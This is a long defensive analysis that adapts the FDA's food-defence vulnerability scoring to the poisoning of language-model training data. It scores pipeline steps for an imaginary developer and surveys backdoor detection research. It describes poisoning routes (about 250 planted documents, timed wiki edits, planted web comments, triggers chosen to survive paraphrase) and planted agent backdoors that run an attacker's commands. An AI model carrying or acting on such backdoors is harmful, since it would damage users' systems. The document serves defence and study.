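A food company can judge impact by estimating the number of illnesses or deaths, or by using the number of servings at risk as a stand-in, but an AI developer needs different measures.

| In food | For a trained model |
|---|---|
| Servings or people at risk | Users who meet the planted behaviour before the developer stops it |
| Illnesses and deaths | Harm from what the model writes, reveals or does |
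| Products containing the ingredient | Models trained on the same corpus or built from the poisoned model |
| Packages a company can recall | Copies of the model and corpus that someone can withdraw and replace |

For a backdoor, the expected number of harmful acts is roughly

uses of the model × share of uses containing the trigger × success rate per use × share that safeguards fail to stop

As an invented example, suppose that an agent carries out a million tasks a day and the trigger appears in one in 10,000 of them, or 100 a day. At the 50.9% success rate in the agent study, the model would try to run the attacker's command about 51 times a day. At the 1.8% rate for the other trigger, it would try about twice a day. If nobody noticed for 60 days and no safeguard intervened, it would make about 3,050 attempts at the higher rate and 110 at the lower.

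The number of harmful acts can exceed the number of people harmed, because one user may meet the trigger repeatedly. FDA makes a similar adjustment for packaged food. A 1,000-pound batch of breakfast cereal contains 16,000 servings but fills only 666 boxes, so if three people share each box, about 2,000 people are at risk. A developer could likewise count accounts or organisations as well as uses.

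A planted preference has no trigger and can affect everyone who asks about the subject, so the relevant number is how many people would decide differently because of the model's answer. That number is hard to estimate, and the likelihood tests in the experiments don't measure it. A slight bias between two aircraft makers would probably do little harm even across millions of conversations, but the same bias between two drugs could do a lot.

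Severity depends heavily on what the model can do. Gibberish is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot but could be dangerous in a system that relays emergency calls. A command to delete files does nothing in a chatbot without access to a computer, but could shut down a hospital's records system if an agent with an administrator's permissions carried it out. The developer should therefore assess the most powerful uses it permits as well as the most common ones. FDA advises basing the estimate for a food ingredient on its most common use, but doing the same for AI would miss the risk from a model that most people use for chat and a few use to run important systems.

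The number of users can also understate the possible harm when other developers build on a model or its data. A small research model may have few users while its corpus goes into dozens of larger models. An organisation that publishes a corpus should count the users of those models too, as far as it can find them. It often can't, as the LAION-5B image collection showed. Whether a model built from a poisoned one keeps the backdoor depends on the further training. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, more pretraining on clean text only slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

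A model that people use only through the developer's own servers is easier to recall than food, because the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once. But the developer needs a replacement, and an earlier version may have been trained on the same poisoned corpus. If the developer has published the model for download, it can ask people to stop using their copies but cannot take them back.

Training a clean replacement can also be slow. Hu and colleagues took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors to pretrain the 4-billion-parameter model alone, and a frontier model takes far more computing. Further training may remove the backdoor with less computing, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger will struggle to check whether it worked. Deleting the original web page doesn't remove the poison from crawls that have already saved it, and other developers may keep training new models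 on those crawls for years.

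## Scoring each step: a worked vulnerability assessment

For every step, the food rule requires a company to consider impact, access and an attacker's ability to succeed, but it does not specify how to turn these into a decision. FDA suggests either comparing each step with a list of risky activities, which is quick, or giving each step a score, which is slower. A company can also combine the two. No such guidance exists for training data, but a developer could adapt the scoring method.

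### Four risky activities

FDA's list of risky activities came from CARVER+Shock, a version of a tool the US military developed for choosing targets. Assessors score each part of a system for criticality (how much damage an attack there would do), accessibility, recuperability (how quickly the system would recover), vulnerability, effect, and recognisability (how easily an attacker would identify the target). "Shock" adds the combined health, economic and psychological impact.

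FDA and other agencies used the tool in more than 50 assessments of different foods. As FDA explained in its 2013 proposal, the teams included experts in law enforcement, food science, regulation and public health as well as people who knew how to make the food. Criticality, accessibility and vulnerability proved the most useful factors for judging a single plant, and they correspond to the rule's impact, access and ability to succeed. Four activities, which FDA calls key activity types, consistently came out as the most vulnerable, whatever the food:

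- Bulk liquid receiving and loading: workers open hatches and attach hoses to tankers, and the sloshing liquid would mix in a contaminant.
- Liquid storage and handling: tanks often have a hatch or sampling port, and many stir their contents.
- Secondary ingredient handling: people open, weigh and add minor ingredients such as spices or vitamins, and a small amount goes into a lot of food.
- Mixing and similar activities: mixing, grinding or coating would spread a contaminant through the product.

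Under FDA's 2019 draft guidance, a company that uses this method marks every step that fits one of these descriptions as an actionable process step and needs no countermeasures at the others. In FDA's example of a peanut butter plant, three of 18 steps qualify: grinding, mixing, and ingredient storage (sugar, oil and salt). Storage qualifies only because workers return opened containers to the storeroom. Roasting does not qualify because the roaster is closed and does not mix the nuts. FDA told companies that it "has done most of the work for you" in *Revised Draft Guidance for Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2019), a slide presentation for a public meeting.

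FDA first proposed listing the four activities in the regulation itself. Some commenters feared that inspectors would then expect countermeasures at all four, even where a plant's own assessment had found no serious vulnerability. FDA moved the list to guidance in 2016, which also made it easier to update.

AI developers have no such list, and producing one would probably take a similar series of assessments. Some of the food activities have rough equivalents in AI development. Vendor data resembles a secondary ingredient, since people handle it directly and a small amount can affect the whole product. Mixing food can spread a contaminant beyond the few people it would otherwise reach, but mixing matters less for training data because a document anywhere in the corpus helps train the one model that everybody uses.

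### Adding up three scores

A company can assess its own plant more closely by scoring each step on the three elements. The access scale runs from 10, for food an inside attacker can simply touch, down to 1, for food nobody can reach. The draft guidance has similar scales for the other two elements.

| Score | Impact (illnesses and deaths, or servings at risk) | Ability to succeed |
|---|---|---|
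| 10 | More than 10,000 | The attacker can work unseen, and the contaminant would spread evenly |
| 8 | 1,001–10,000 | Few people are nearby, and the attacker needs only a little stealth |
| 5 | 100–1,000 | Someone can see the step about half the time, and the attacker could add only about a pocketful unnoticed |
| 3 | 1–99 | People would very probably notice, or a later step would probably remove the contaminant |
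| 1 | None | Success is extremely difficult or impossible |

The assessor adds the three scores. The step is actionable if the total is 26 or more, and not actionable if it is 13 or less. If the total is between 14 and 25, the company has to use its judgement and explain its decision. If any element scores 1, the step is not actionable, however high the other scores are.

FDA's worked example is an imaginary plant that makes breaded morsels in 27 steps. Its mixer holds 2,000 pounds of dough, enough for 3,200 servings. FDA assumes that the contaminant would kill half the people who ate it, which gives 1,600 deaths and an impact score of 8. The mixer also scores 8 for access, because its lid is unsecured, and 8 for ability, because the operator is sometimes away. The total is 24. These are some of the results:

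| Step | Impact | Access | Ability | Total | Actionable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid storage tanks | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 | Yes |
| Adding breading | 8 | 10 | 8 | 26 | Yes |
| Mixer | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | Yes |
| Vitamin tank | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | Yes |
| Weighing machine | 5 | 8 | 5 | 18 | No |
| Conveyor belt | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 | No |
| Packaging | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | No |
| Dry ingredient silo | Not scored | 10 | 1 | None | No |

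Six of the 27 steps are actionable. Four score 26, and the other two are the mixer and the vitamin tank. FDA advises companies to rank the totals and look for a gap below the top group, which in its experience usually contains about 20–25% of the steps. Here the gap is between 24 and 18. The silo is not among the six, despite its open ladder and hatch, because an attacker would have to carry an impractical amount of contaminant to the top.

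Steps with the same total score can be classified differently. In another of FDA's examples, open cans of liquid food sit in a line before their lids are put on. An attacker could easily reach and contaminate them, but there are too few cans for wide-scale harm. The step is therefore not actionable, even though it scores 21 (3 for impact, 10 for access and 8 for ability). FDA suggests that another step scoring 21 might be actionable if its impact score were 8.

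FDA has not said how many casualties count as wide-scale harm. According to FDA's slides, such harm requires all three elements to be elevated, and the number of casualties is not the only consideration. A company whose scores fall in the middle range therefore has little to check its judgement against.

The hybrid method starts with the four activities and scores only the steps that need a closer look. FDA illustrates it with an almond and cranberry bar. Five of the 15 steps involve one of the four activities, but the company doubts that two of them are vulnerable, so it scores those two. The syrup mixer is fully enclosed, so it scores 1 for access and the company rules it out. The cooling tank's hatch opens only when the tank is empty, so it totals only 11 and the company rules it out too, leaving three actionable steps. This takes less work than scoring all 15 steps and may require fewer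 countermeasures than using the four activities alone.

### A worked example for training data

Larch, an imaginary developer, is building a corpus from a new web crawl, several older crawls, a wiki snapshot, public code, vendor documents, and synthetic text that a language model produces by rephrasing web pages. Every number and score in its assessment is illustrative.

Larch first chooses a representative attack, cautiously assuming that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor that makes its agent run an attacker's command. Larch supposes that the backdoor would cause 25 harmful acts a day despite safeguards, or 2,250 over the 90 days it thinks would pass before it noticed. If each act harmed a different person, the impact would score 8 on the FDA's scale.

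Every step gets the same impact score because the poison ends up in the same model wherever it enters. The morsel plant's impact scores range from 3 to 10 because some steps hold much more food than others. If Larch also supplied its finished corpus to other developers, the impact score could rise to 10 for every step that feeds the corpus.

Larch ignores removable protections such as storage permissions when it scores access, as FDA does. At each step, it considers both outsiders and insiders and uses whichever gives the higher total. It scores ability by judging how hard it would be to get the 250 documents into the finished corpus unnoticed.

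| Step (illustrative) | Impact | Access | Ability to succeed | Total | Actionable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the finished corpus | 8 | 8: staff can edit the files with ordinary tools | 10: nobody checks the text again, and one upload could add all the documents | 26 | Yes |
| Receiving vendor data | 8 | 8: freelancers write the documents, but must first get the work | 8: one freelancer could supply 250 documents, and Larch reads only a few | 24 | Yes |
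| Crawling the web | 8 | 10: anyone can publish a page | 5: nobody is watching, but the filters remove most pages | 23 | Yes |
| Collecting public code | 8 | 10: anyone can start a project | 5: few people read new projects, but the filters remove many files | 23 | Yes |
| Downloading the wiki snapshot | 8 | 10: anyone can edit most articles | 3: editors would probably notice hundreds of similar edits | 21 | No |
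| Rewriting pages as synthetic text | 8 | 5: staff can change the model's instructions but do not write its output | 5: one change could alter thousands of documents, but staff read samples | 18 | Yes |
| Setting the filters | 8 | 3: the filters delete text and cannot add any | 3: the attacker would also have to plant text at another step | 14 | No |
| Using crawls finished before 2020 | 8 | 1: nobody can add a page to a finished crawl | Not scored | None | No |

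Larch would assess its stored copies of the old crawls separately, since an employee could still edit those.

Five of the eight steps are actionable, a much higher share than FDA usually finds. One reason is that Larch has scored only a few steps, most of them fairly exposed. The totals also fall gradually from 26 to 18, with no clear gap.

Larch treats the rewriting step as actionable, with a score of 18, but not the wiki, which scores 21. It judges that an attacker would struggle to make hundreds of suspicious edits to the wiki, while a single altered instruction in the rewriting step could poison thousands of documents. One of FDA's examples has the same three scores as the rewriting step, and FDA suggests that a plant might reasonably call it actionable. The decision on the wiki is less clear, because an attacker could spread the edits over many accounts and make them just before the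 snapshot. That might justify a 5, which would raise the wiki's total to 23, the same as the web crawl.

### When one score changes

The web crawl's score of 5 for ability is the most doubtful in the table. It depends on the inclusion probability, which Larch has not measured for its own pipeline, so the score is based on the 0.13% estimated for comments in a public pipeline. The score might rise to 8 if Larch's true figure were ten times higher, or fall to 3 if it were ten times lower.

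| Crawl's score for ability (illustrative) | Total | Rank among the eight steps | Actionable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26 | First, tied with storage | Yes, automatically |
| 5 | 23 | Third, tied with code | Yes, by judgement |
| 3 | 21 | Fourth, tied with the wiki | No, if Larch treats it like the wiki |

So the largest source of text could be a top priority or need no countermeasure, depending on a figure that Larch has only guessed.

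If Larch assumed an attack of 500,000 documents, the full amount in the agent experiment, several scores would change. The crawl and the code would each fall to 3 for ability and 21 in total. The wiki would fall to 1 for ability, because nobody could make that many edits unnoticed. The vendor data would also fall to 1 if the vendor supplies only 200,000 documents altogether. Storage would stay at 26, since an employee could upload half a million documents almost as easily as 250, and rewriting would stay at 18. Only storage and rewriting, both inside the company, would still be actionable.

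Larch could deal with this by recording a range, such as 21–26 for the crawl, instead of a single total. It could also use the range to decide what to investigate first. Running harmless test pages through its own filters could narrow the crawl's range, but scoring the old crawls more carefully would change nothing.

### What a real assessment would need

Larch is imaginary, so its scores are guesses, but an outsider assessing a real developer would have to guess at many of the same things. A proper assessment needs at least the following information.

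| Information | What it helps the assessor judge | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Document lineage: where each document came from and how the developer changed it | Who could have written or altered the text | The developer, and whoever collected the data |
| Content hashes: short fingerprints that change when the text changes | Whether anyone edited a file after its publisher or the developer made the hash | Dataset publishers and the developer |
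| Filter settings, including past versions | How much planted text would get through | The developer's data team |
| Staff access logs, including those for software agents | Who can change the data, and who has done so | The developer's security team and its cloud provider |
| Vendor terms | Who writes the data, whether the vendor can subcontract, and what it must check | The developer's purchasing team and the vendor |
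| Test training runs with harmless backdoors | How much poison a behaviour needs, and whether post-training removes it | The developer's research team |

Most developers do not publish any of these in full. Many describe their filters in general terms, and some give exact thresholds. Olmo 3's developers published all its data, so anyone can compute hashes of the documents and trace many of them to a source. Even open projects do not normally publish staff access logs or vendor contracts. Researchers have published training experiments with planted backdoors, but mostly on models much smaller than the ones people use.

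There are good reasons to keep some of this private. Exact filter settings help an attacker test drafts, and access logs contain personal information. FDA was similarly cautious about its own assessments, saying in 2013 that one advantage of publishing the four key activities was that it did not have to reveal how vulnerable each step was for particular foods. An internal assessor, or an outside auditor bound to secrecy, could use the information without making it public.

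The information is also scattered across the company. A data engineer may know the filters well but have never seen the vendor's contract, and the purchasing team is unlikely to know which files a contractor can edit. FDA's advice to draw the team from different parts of the plant therefore applies at least as strongly to a developer.

### What the totals hide

The FDA acknowledged in 2013 that CARVER+Shock scores are "somewhat subjective" and hard to compare between foods. Its later scales are simpler, but they still reduce very different situations to a few whole numbers.

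The gap in scores that FDA tells companies to look for comes partly from the scale. A step can score 1, 3, 5, 8 or 10, and FDA made the jump from 5 to 8 larger than the others to help separate vulnerable steps from the rest. In the morsel plant, every actionable step scores at least 8 on all three elements, and no other step does. With evenly spaced scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the gap between the vitamin tank and the weighing machine would shrink from six points to four.

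The choice of method can also change a total. The plant's vitamin tank could contaminate 12,800 servings, which FDA converts into 6,400 deaths and a score of 8. A company that counted servings instead would give the same tank a 10. The total would rise from 24 to 26, so the decision would no longer be a matter of judgement.

Some facts affect two scores. FDA estimates that an attacker could stand at the conveyor belt for only three minutes before someone noticed. This lowers the score for ability, and it also lowers the score for impact, because only 300 pounds of food would pass in that time. Both scores depend on the same guess about how alert the workers are, so they are not independent evidence that the step is safe.

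A backdoor that harmed 20,000 people would get the top score of 10, and so would one that harmed 20 million. That may be good enough for a food plant, but the developer of a popular model would need higher bands, or at least to record the estimate behind each score.

Adding the scores also treats two points of access as equal to two points of impact, which nothing in the scales supports. A developer that has measured something directly, such as the share of planted pages that pass its filters, should use that measurement in its decision as well as the score.

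Even so, scoring helps in practice because it makes the assessor look at every step and write down a reason that someone else can challenge. In Larch's table, the reasons are more useful than the totals, because anyone who knows how wiki editors work can dispute the 3 but can't say much about a total of 21 on its own.

### A threat assessment without attackers

A more basic objection is that this kind of assessment never considers whether anyone wants to attack, and better scales would not fix that. Dalziel (2011), in *Assessing the terrorist threat to the food supply*, found "a surprising lack of any terrorists" in discussions of food defence. Analysts identified a weakness, imagined someone exploiting it, and treated that scenario as a threat. Dalziel wanted them to find out first who intended to attack food and whether those people had the means.

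He compares this with British fears of German bombing before the Second World War. British planners focused so much on their own vulnerability that they overlooked the limited range of German aircraft, which could not make such raids without airfields in France or Belgium.

Dalziel then examined the common beliefs that terrorists were a real threat to the food supply, that attacking it was easy, and that accidental outbreaks showed how much harm an attack could do. He found little public evidence for any of the three. Extremist manuals discussed poisons, but for assassinations, and experts who examined the instructions found them full of errors. A database of 87,000 terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2008 listed 127 against food or water supplies, of which 115 were physical assaults on targets such as delivery trucks. In an earlier study, Dalziel had counted 391 deaths and 4,355 injuries from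 malicious food contamination between 1950 and 2008. Ordinary foodborne illness was killing an estimated 5,000 people a year in the United States alone.

The deadliest cases in that study happened at restaurants, shops and similar places, and the most common happened in homes and workplaces. Part 121, which applies mainly to large factories, covers none of these places.

This record is good evidence that mass poisoning is rare. It is weaker evidence of how bad the worst case could be, since a single successful attack on a large plant could exceed the total for all 58 years. The 2019 draft guidance adds newer evidence of intent, citing reports that terrorist groups had urged their followers to poison food and had tested poisons on prisoners. It offers much less evidence of the ability to poison thousands of people.

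FDA also moved closer to Dalziel's view. In a document declassified in 2003, the agency saw a "high likelihood" that food terrorism would affect a significant number of people within a year. By 2016, it considered an attack unlikely and knew of no imminent, credible threat.

Dalziel's criticism weakens the case for having a programme more than it weakens the scoring method. A company that has already decided to protect its plant can still use the scores to decide where to start. But a total of 26 means only that a capable attacker could do great harm at that step. It is not evidence that such an attacker exists, or a basis for deciding how much to spend.

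For training data, the evidence of intent is mixed. Projects such as Poison Fountain are real attempts at contamination, but there is much less evidence that anyone is trying to harm large numbers of people through a trained model. Attackers need less equipment than food terrorists do.

Dalziel distinguishes between what an attacker can do when there are no defences and what the attacker can do once the defender responds. Most training experiments measure something close to the first, while Graf and colleagues' estimate of how many comments survive filtering is closer to the second. A developer could take account of Dalziel's criticism by noting next to each total whether it knows of anyone who has tried that route and how far they got.

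### Acting only on a credible threat

In 2013, FDA invited comments on letting companies wait to take precautions until somebody seemed to be planning an attack, and some companies liked the idea. Oilseed processors pointed out that nobody had ever attacked or threatened their industry. Other commenters proposed a compromise in which every company would assess its vulnerabilities and write a basic plan, but would add countermeasures only when the government identified a credible threat to a particular food.

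FDA replied in 2016 that acting only then "may not be sufficient to prevent wide scale public health harm". The agency might never receive a specific warning, or the warning might leave out the food, the contaminant or the place. Even with a warning, FDA would have to reach every relevant plant quickly, and many plants would not have time to find their vulnerable steps, choose countermeasures and train staff. FDA therefore required countermeasures in advance, but it kept the power to make companies reanalyse their plans when a credible threat appears, so that they could add measures such as product testing.

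FDA's answer is convincing about the delay but less so about the cost, because a late response may still be better if the threat is remote enough and the countermeasure is expensive. The compromise would have avoided some of the delay, since the companies would already have known which of their steps were vulnerable.

Delay is a serious problem for training data too. When a developer hears about a poisoning campaign, a crawler may have saved the pages months earlier, and a model may already have trained on them. If the developer knows what the poisoned pages look like, it can still find them in its stored corpus and leave them out of the next model's training data, but this does not repair the current model.

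A developer could reasonably adopt a version of the compromise. Assessing the steps and keeping records are fairly cheap, and they have to come first because a company can't recreate an access log it never kept. More expensive measures, such as having people review every document from a suspect source, could wait for evidence that someone is using that source to contaminate the data. The exceptions are steps such as Larch's corpus storage, where a warning would probably come too late.

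## Choosing countermeasures and checking that they hold

Part 121 lets a facility choose its own countermeasure for each actionable process step, as long as it explains in writing why the measure is enough. According to FDA, the explanation will generally show that the measure makes the food harder to reach or harder to contaminate unnoticed. A lock on a storage tank's hatch makes the food harder to reach. Under what FDA calls a "buddy system", two employees must always be near the tank, so an attacker would have to add the contaminant in front of a colleague.

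A measure has to suit the step it protects. Locked outer doors and identity badges are too general on their own, but a facility can build on them, for example by letting only certain badge holders into the ingredient room. FDA warns against relying on background checks alone, because they may be out of date or miss signs of trouble. A good measure can be nearly free. If a supervisor already inspects a tank after cleaning, FDA suggests moving the inspection to just before workers refill it, so that it covers the time the tank stood open.

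### Keeping a countermeasure working

One of FDA's examples involves all four of the rule's management duties. A plant puts a lock on a mixer, but the worker often leaves it off because it is a nuisance when he or she has to keep opening the lid to look at the mix. The production supervisor notices and records this, which is monitoring. The plant retrains the worker, which is corrective action. Someone later reviews the records, which is verification, and sees that the worker is still leaving the mixer unlocked. The plant then has to reanalyse that part of its plan, which is the fourth duty, and find a different measure.

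Some commenters thought a worker who found a door propped open should be able to shut it without recording it. FDA refused, because without a record nobody could tell a single lapse from a habit. It did allow automatic systems that record only failures, such as an alarm that logs each time a door stays unlocked. The plant must test such an alarm by sometimes leaving the door unlocked on purpose. FDA estimated that US companies would spend $62 million a year on monitoring, corrective action and verification, more than twice the $28 million they would spend on the countermeasures themselves.

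Verification usually means reading records, but FDA's 2020 draft guidance also describes a "penetration audit". In its example, only workers with red caps and special badges may go near a breading machine. Once a month, at irregular times and without warning, a manager sends in an employee who has neither and watches to see whether the others escort that person out.

FDA originally proposed that plants verify that their measures were effective, but it dropped that requirement. A plant now mainly verifies that staff apply each measure as planned. If the plant's written explanation of why a measure works is wrong, the records will not show the error.

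### Which omissions would be mistakes for data

The food safety rule, Part 117, can require a plant to validate its controls scientifically, test its products, check its suppliers, and evaluate any food it made while a control was failing. Part 121, the food defence rule, requires none of these. FDA left them out because most food defence measures restrict access and plants can rarely validate such measures, and because a lapse seldom means anyone has contaminated the food.

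This reasoning applies better to a developer's stored files than to its web data. Strangers constantly add text to the web, and a broken filter lets in whatever they have already written, even if none of them knows it is broken.

Leaving out validation would be a mistake for filters. Unlike a lock, a filter makes the same kind of decision millions of times, so a developer can plant test pages and measure how many get through.

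Leaving out supplier checks would be a bigger mistake, because outsiders supply most of the material. A developer can't audit every website, but it can check the dataset publishers and vendors that collect text for it. One of FDA's sample plans includes a limited check of this kind. A technician compares the number on a tanker's tamper-evident seal with the number in the supplier's paperwork, and rejects the load if they differ. That would reveal whether someone opened the tanker in transit, but not whether the supplier's own staff had contaminated the contents.

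When a countermeasure fails, the developer should also evaluate the data it left exposed, because this is much easier than evaluating food. Syrup from an unlocked tank looks like any other syrup, and a plant can't test it for every poison. A developer can compare stored text with an earlier record. If too many people could edit a corpus for three weeks, the developer can check each file against a hash made before then and see exactly which changed.

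The omission of product testing is the easiest to defend. Tests for backdoors in a finished model are useful, but they miss too many backdoors for a developer to rely on them, and a legal duty to pass such a test might encourage that reliance.

### A food defence plan for a corpus

Larch, the imaginary developer, found that its most vulnerable steps were in corpus storage, vendor data and the web crawl. It could write a plan for them in the form a food company uses. The entries are illustrative.

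| Step | Countermeasure and reason | Monitoring | Corrective action | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the finished corpus | Hash every file and keep the hashes where people who can edit the corpus cannot change them, so that any later edit shows | A program compares the hashes weekly and just before training | Restore the changed files and find out who changed them | Someone alters a test file and checks that the program reports it |
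| Receiving vendor data | Accept at most 50 documents from each freelancer, so that 250 would take five accounts | Staff count documents per author in each delivery | Set aside the extra documents and query the vendor | Staff contact a few authors to confirm that they exist and did the work |
| Crawling the web | Remove readers' comments, so that outsiders cannot add text to other people's pages | Staff look for leftover comments in a random sample of pages | Repair the parser and reprocess the affected pages | Someone plants marked comments and counts the survivors |

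None of these would be enough alone. Removing comments, for instance, does nothing about poison that a site's owner publishes.

### Crawls and wikis

If Wikipedia's snapshots were taken at unpredictable times, an attacker could no longer time bad edits to them. Suppose a bad edit lasts ten minutes and the snapshot program copies each article at a secret, random moment within 30 days. The chance of copying the article during those ten minutes is 10 minutes out of 43,200, or about 0.02%. An attacker would need more than a million such edits to get 250 into the snapshot, and editors would notice long before that.

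A developer that has to use the published schedule could instead wait and take only the version of each article that has gone unchanged for a week. Neither measure helps against a website's owner, who can leave poisoned content up for as long as necessary.

Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating pages with newly added comments as riskier, but they did not test this. The method would flag almost every active discussion on the web, and an attacker could wait until the comments were no longer new. A developer could still use it to decide which pages need closer filtering.

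Their other suggestions concern how much to trust each source. A developer could remove comments, filter them separately from the article above, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Removing comments would block nearly all poisoning by this route if the parser recognised every comment, but the model would lose useful material, such as readers' corrections. Giving pages less weight has a smaller effect. If a developer keeps one in five of these pages at random, 250 poisoned documents become about 50, and the attacker can compensate by trying five times as many pages.

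Website operators may be best placed to stop planted comments. WordPress, a common program for publishing websites, was present on 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' platform count. If operators of WordPress sites required accounts or limited how fast people could post, every developer that crawls those sites would benefit.

Source weighting is harder in languages with little text online. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can more easily saturate the web in such a language. Developers also have less text in that language to train on, so they can't discard doubtful sources as freely as they can in English.

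### Vendors and stored data

A hash reveals edits made to a file after it was hashed but not poison that was already there, so a developer has to hash vendor data on delivery and hash the corpus again after the last filter. The developer also has to hash the filter settings and the instructions for rewriting text, since changing them can change the corpus without anyone editing a document directly.

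A developer can also require a second person to approve each change to the data. This stops one employee, or someone with one employee's stolen password, from adding documents alone. But nobody can read a change that affects a million documents, so the approver may approve it without checking. A better method is to approve the program that makes the change and its input data, then run the program again on a separate computer. If the two outputs have different hashes, someone or something has interfered. This works only for programs that always produce the same output from the same input, which is easier to arrange for a filter than for a language model that rewrites text.

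A developer that builds on someone else's work has more suppliers to check. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run malicious code. A clean corpus does not protect a developer that starts from a checkpoint in which someone has already planted a backdoor.

The arguments for hashes, limits per freelancer and second approvals are based on reasoning about how attacks work, as is FDA's argument for locks. The reasoning is strong for stored files, because any edit changes the hash. It is weaker for data from vendors, because an attacker may be able to open five freelance accounts almost as easily as one.

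### What rewriting removes

Rewriting web pages with a language model also removes some poison. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. The paraphrases dropped nearly all the strings of random characters but kept about two-thirds of the claims that one company was better than another.

In the test with harmful answers, the poison consisted of a harmful question, a nonsense word as the trigger, and an answer that complied. The content of the answer survived in 70% of the documents, far more often than the trigger did. Without the trigger, the model is unlikely to learn the backdoor, but it may still learn from the harmful answers. The other triggers the researchers tried survived about as often as the nonsense word, or less often. An attacker might do better with an ordinary phrase that fits the surrounding text, because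 paraphrasing would be less likely to remove it.

Rewriting may even help propaganda, because polished prose can make a false claim more persuasive. The developer also has to leave the original pages out of the training data, since a model trained on both versions is still exposed to all the poisoned text.

### Testing filters with marked pages

A developer can run the data equivalent of FDA's penetration audit by adding harmless test comments to a copy of a crawl. Someone outside the filtering team should write the comments and give each one an invented phrase that is easy to search for. The developer should delete the copy afterwards.

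At the rates that Graf and colleagues measured, about 4% of the comments would survive text extraction and filtering. A test with 1,000 comments would then leave about 40, though the count would usually vary by chance between 28 and 52. Such a test is precise enough to detect a new filter that halves the survival rate, but not one that cuts it by a tenth.

Even if none of 1,000 test comments survives, the true survival rate could still be as high as 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an attacker who placed 100,000 comments might get 300 into the corpus. To rule this out, a developer has to plant far more test comments, which is easy because software can write and count them.

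The test covers only the kinds of poison its writers thought to imitate, so they should vary the style, subject and length, and not tell the filtering team what to expect.

### What a scan of the finished model can find

The largest public effort to find backdoors in trained models was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It started in 2020 and tested detectors for models that work with images, text and other data. Its scope was limited to examining models after training, because an organisation that gets a model from someone else often cannot see the training data to search it for poison.

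*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that triggers it. It was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew, but it takes much more computing.

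Adapting both methods to other kinds of model took a lot of work. The teams also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these too, so a detector's alarm may indicate a real danger without showing that anyone planted it.

Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. An attacker can use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as a trigger, and there are far too many possible inputs to search.

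Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested detection on about 800 language models that they had built with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They asked whether a tester could recover the trigger. The tester could inspect the model and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but did not have the training data or a clean model for comparison. Three automatic search methods never recovered the trigger, and instead found other strings that broke the model's safety training.

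A much simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 words and word fragments, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often they caused the bad behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had put the real trigger on the list, and they inserted each candidate in the position used during training. This shows that a tester can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than thinking of it.

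The list method also becomes impractical for longer triggers. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, and testing every ordered pair of those candidates on the same prompts would take about 86 billion. Most of the models had also learned their backdoors from fine-tuning data that was 10% poison, far more than an attacker on the web could hope for. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model that is unusually easy to trick into breaking its rules deserves suspicion.

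Newer scanners try to avoid guessing the trigger. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), poisoned models are hard to detect because they behave normally under almost all conditions. Microsoft's researchers therefore look for traces inside the model. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, their scanner relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise training data and on unusual patterns in how they process a trigger. It does not require advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Memorisation may be a weaker clue if the attacker writes 250 different documents instead of repeating the same text.

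*BackFlush* (2026), which proposes a rival method, criticises earlier detectors for assuming narrow, explicit triggers. One of these detectors looks for answers that the model gives with suspiciously high confidence. Such detectors handle planted misinformation poorly, and many need repeated training or an exhaustive search. The assumption about triggers matters for pretraining, where a planted preference may have no trigger to find.

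Another approach is to check each request while the model is in use. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports tests of a detector called UNMASK on four retrained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, which writes by filling in blanks rather than adding one word after another. The detector distinguished triggered requests from clean ones with at least 88% accuracy. Given one of each, it would score the triggered request higher at least 97% of the time.

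Those figures are much less impressive when triggers are rare. Some of the tests set the detector to flag 5% of clean requests. If an agent handled a million requests a day and 100 contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 50,000 false alarms and catch at most 100 real cases. A developer could not investigate them all, but it could ask for human approval before the agent ran a command while handling a flagged request.

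The researchers also tried to train a backdoor that would hide from the detector, and the backdoor stopped working. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one unusual type of model. Someone who poisons web pages can't change the training procedure in this way, but may be able to choose a less conspicuous trigger.

### After finding poison

FDA does not treat every failed countermeasure as an attack. If a lock is open, someone probably forgot to close it. If someone has cut the lock and no maintenance worker knows why, employees should report it to management or security. An unexplained change in a file's hash is more like the cut lock than the open one, and a developer should investigate it before using the file.

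| Action | When it makes sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the source | A credible suspicion, before training | Lost text and some staff time |
| Restrict the model | The planted behaviour could cause serious harm, even if tests are unfinished | Lost features or an interruption for users |
| Train the model further on clean data | The behaviour is known and easy to test | Some computing, and doubt about what remains |
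| Retrain from a clean corpus | The behaviour is serious and the developer cannot contain it | Most of the original computing, and a long delay |

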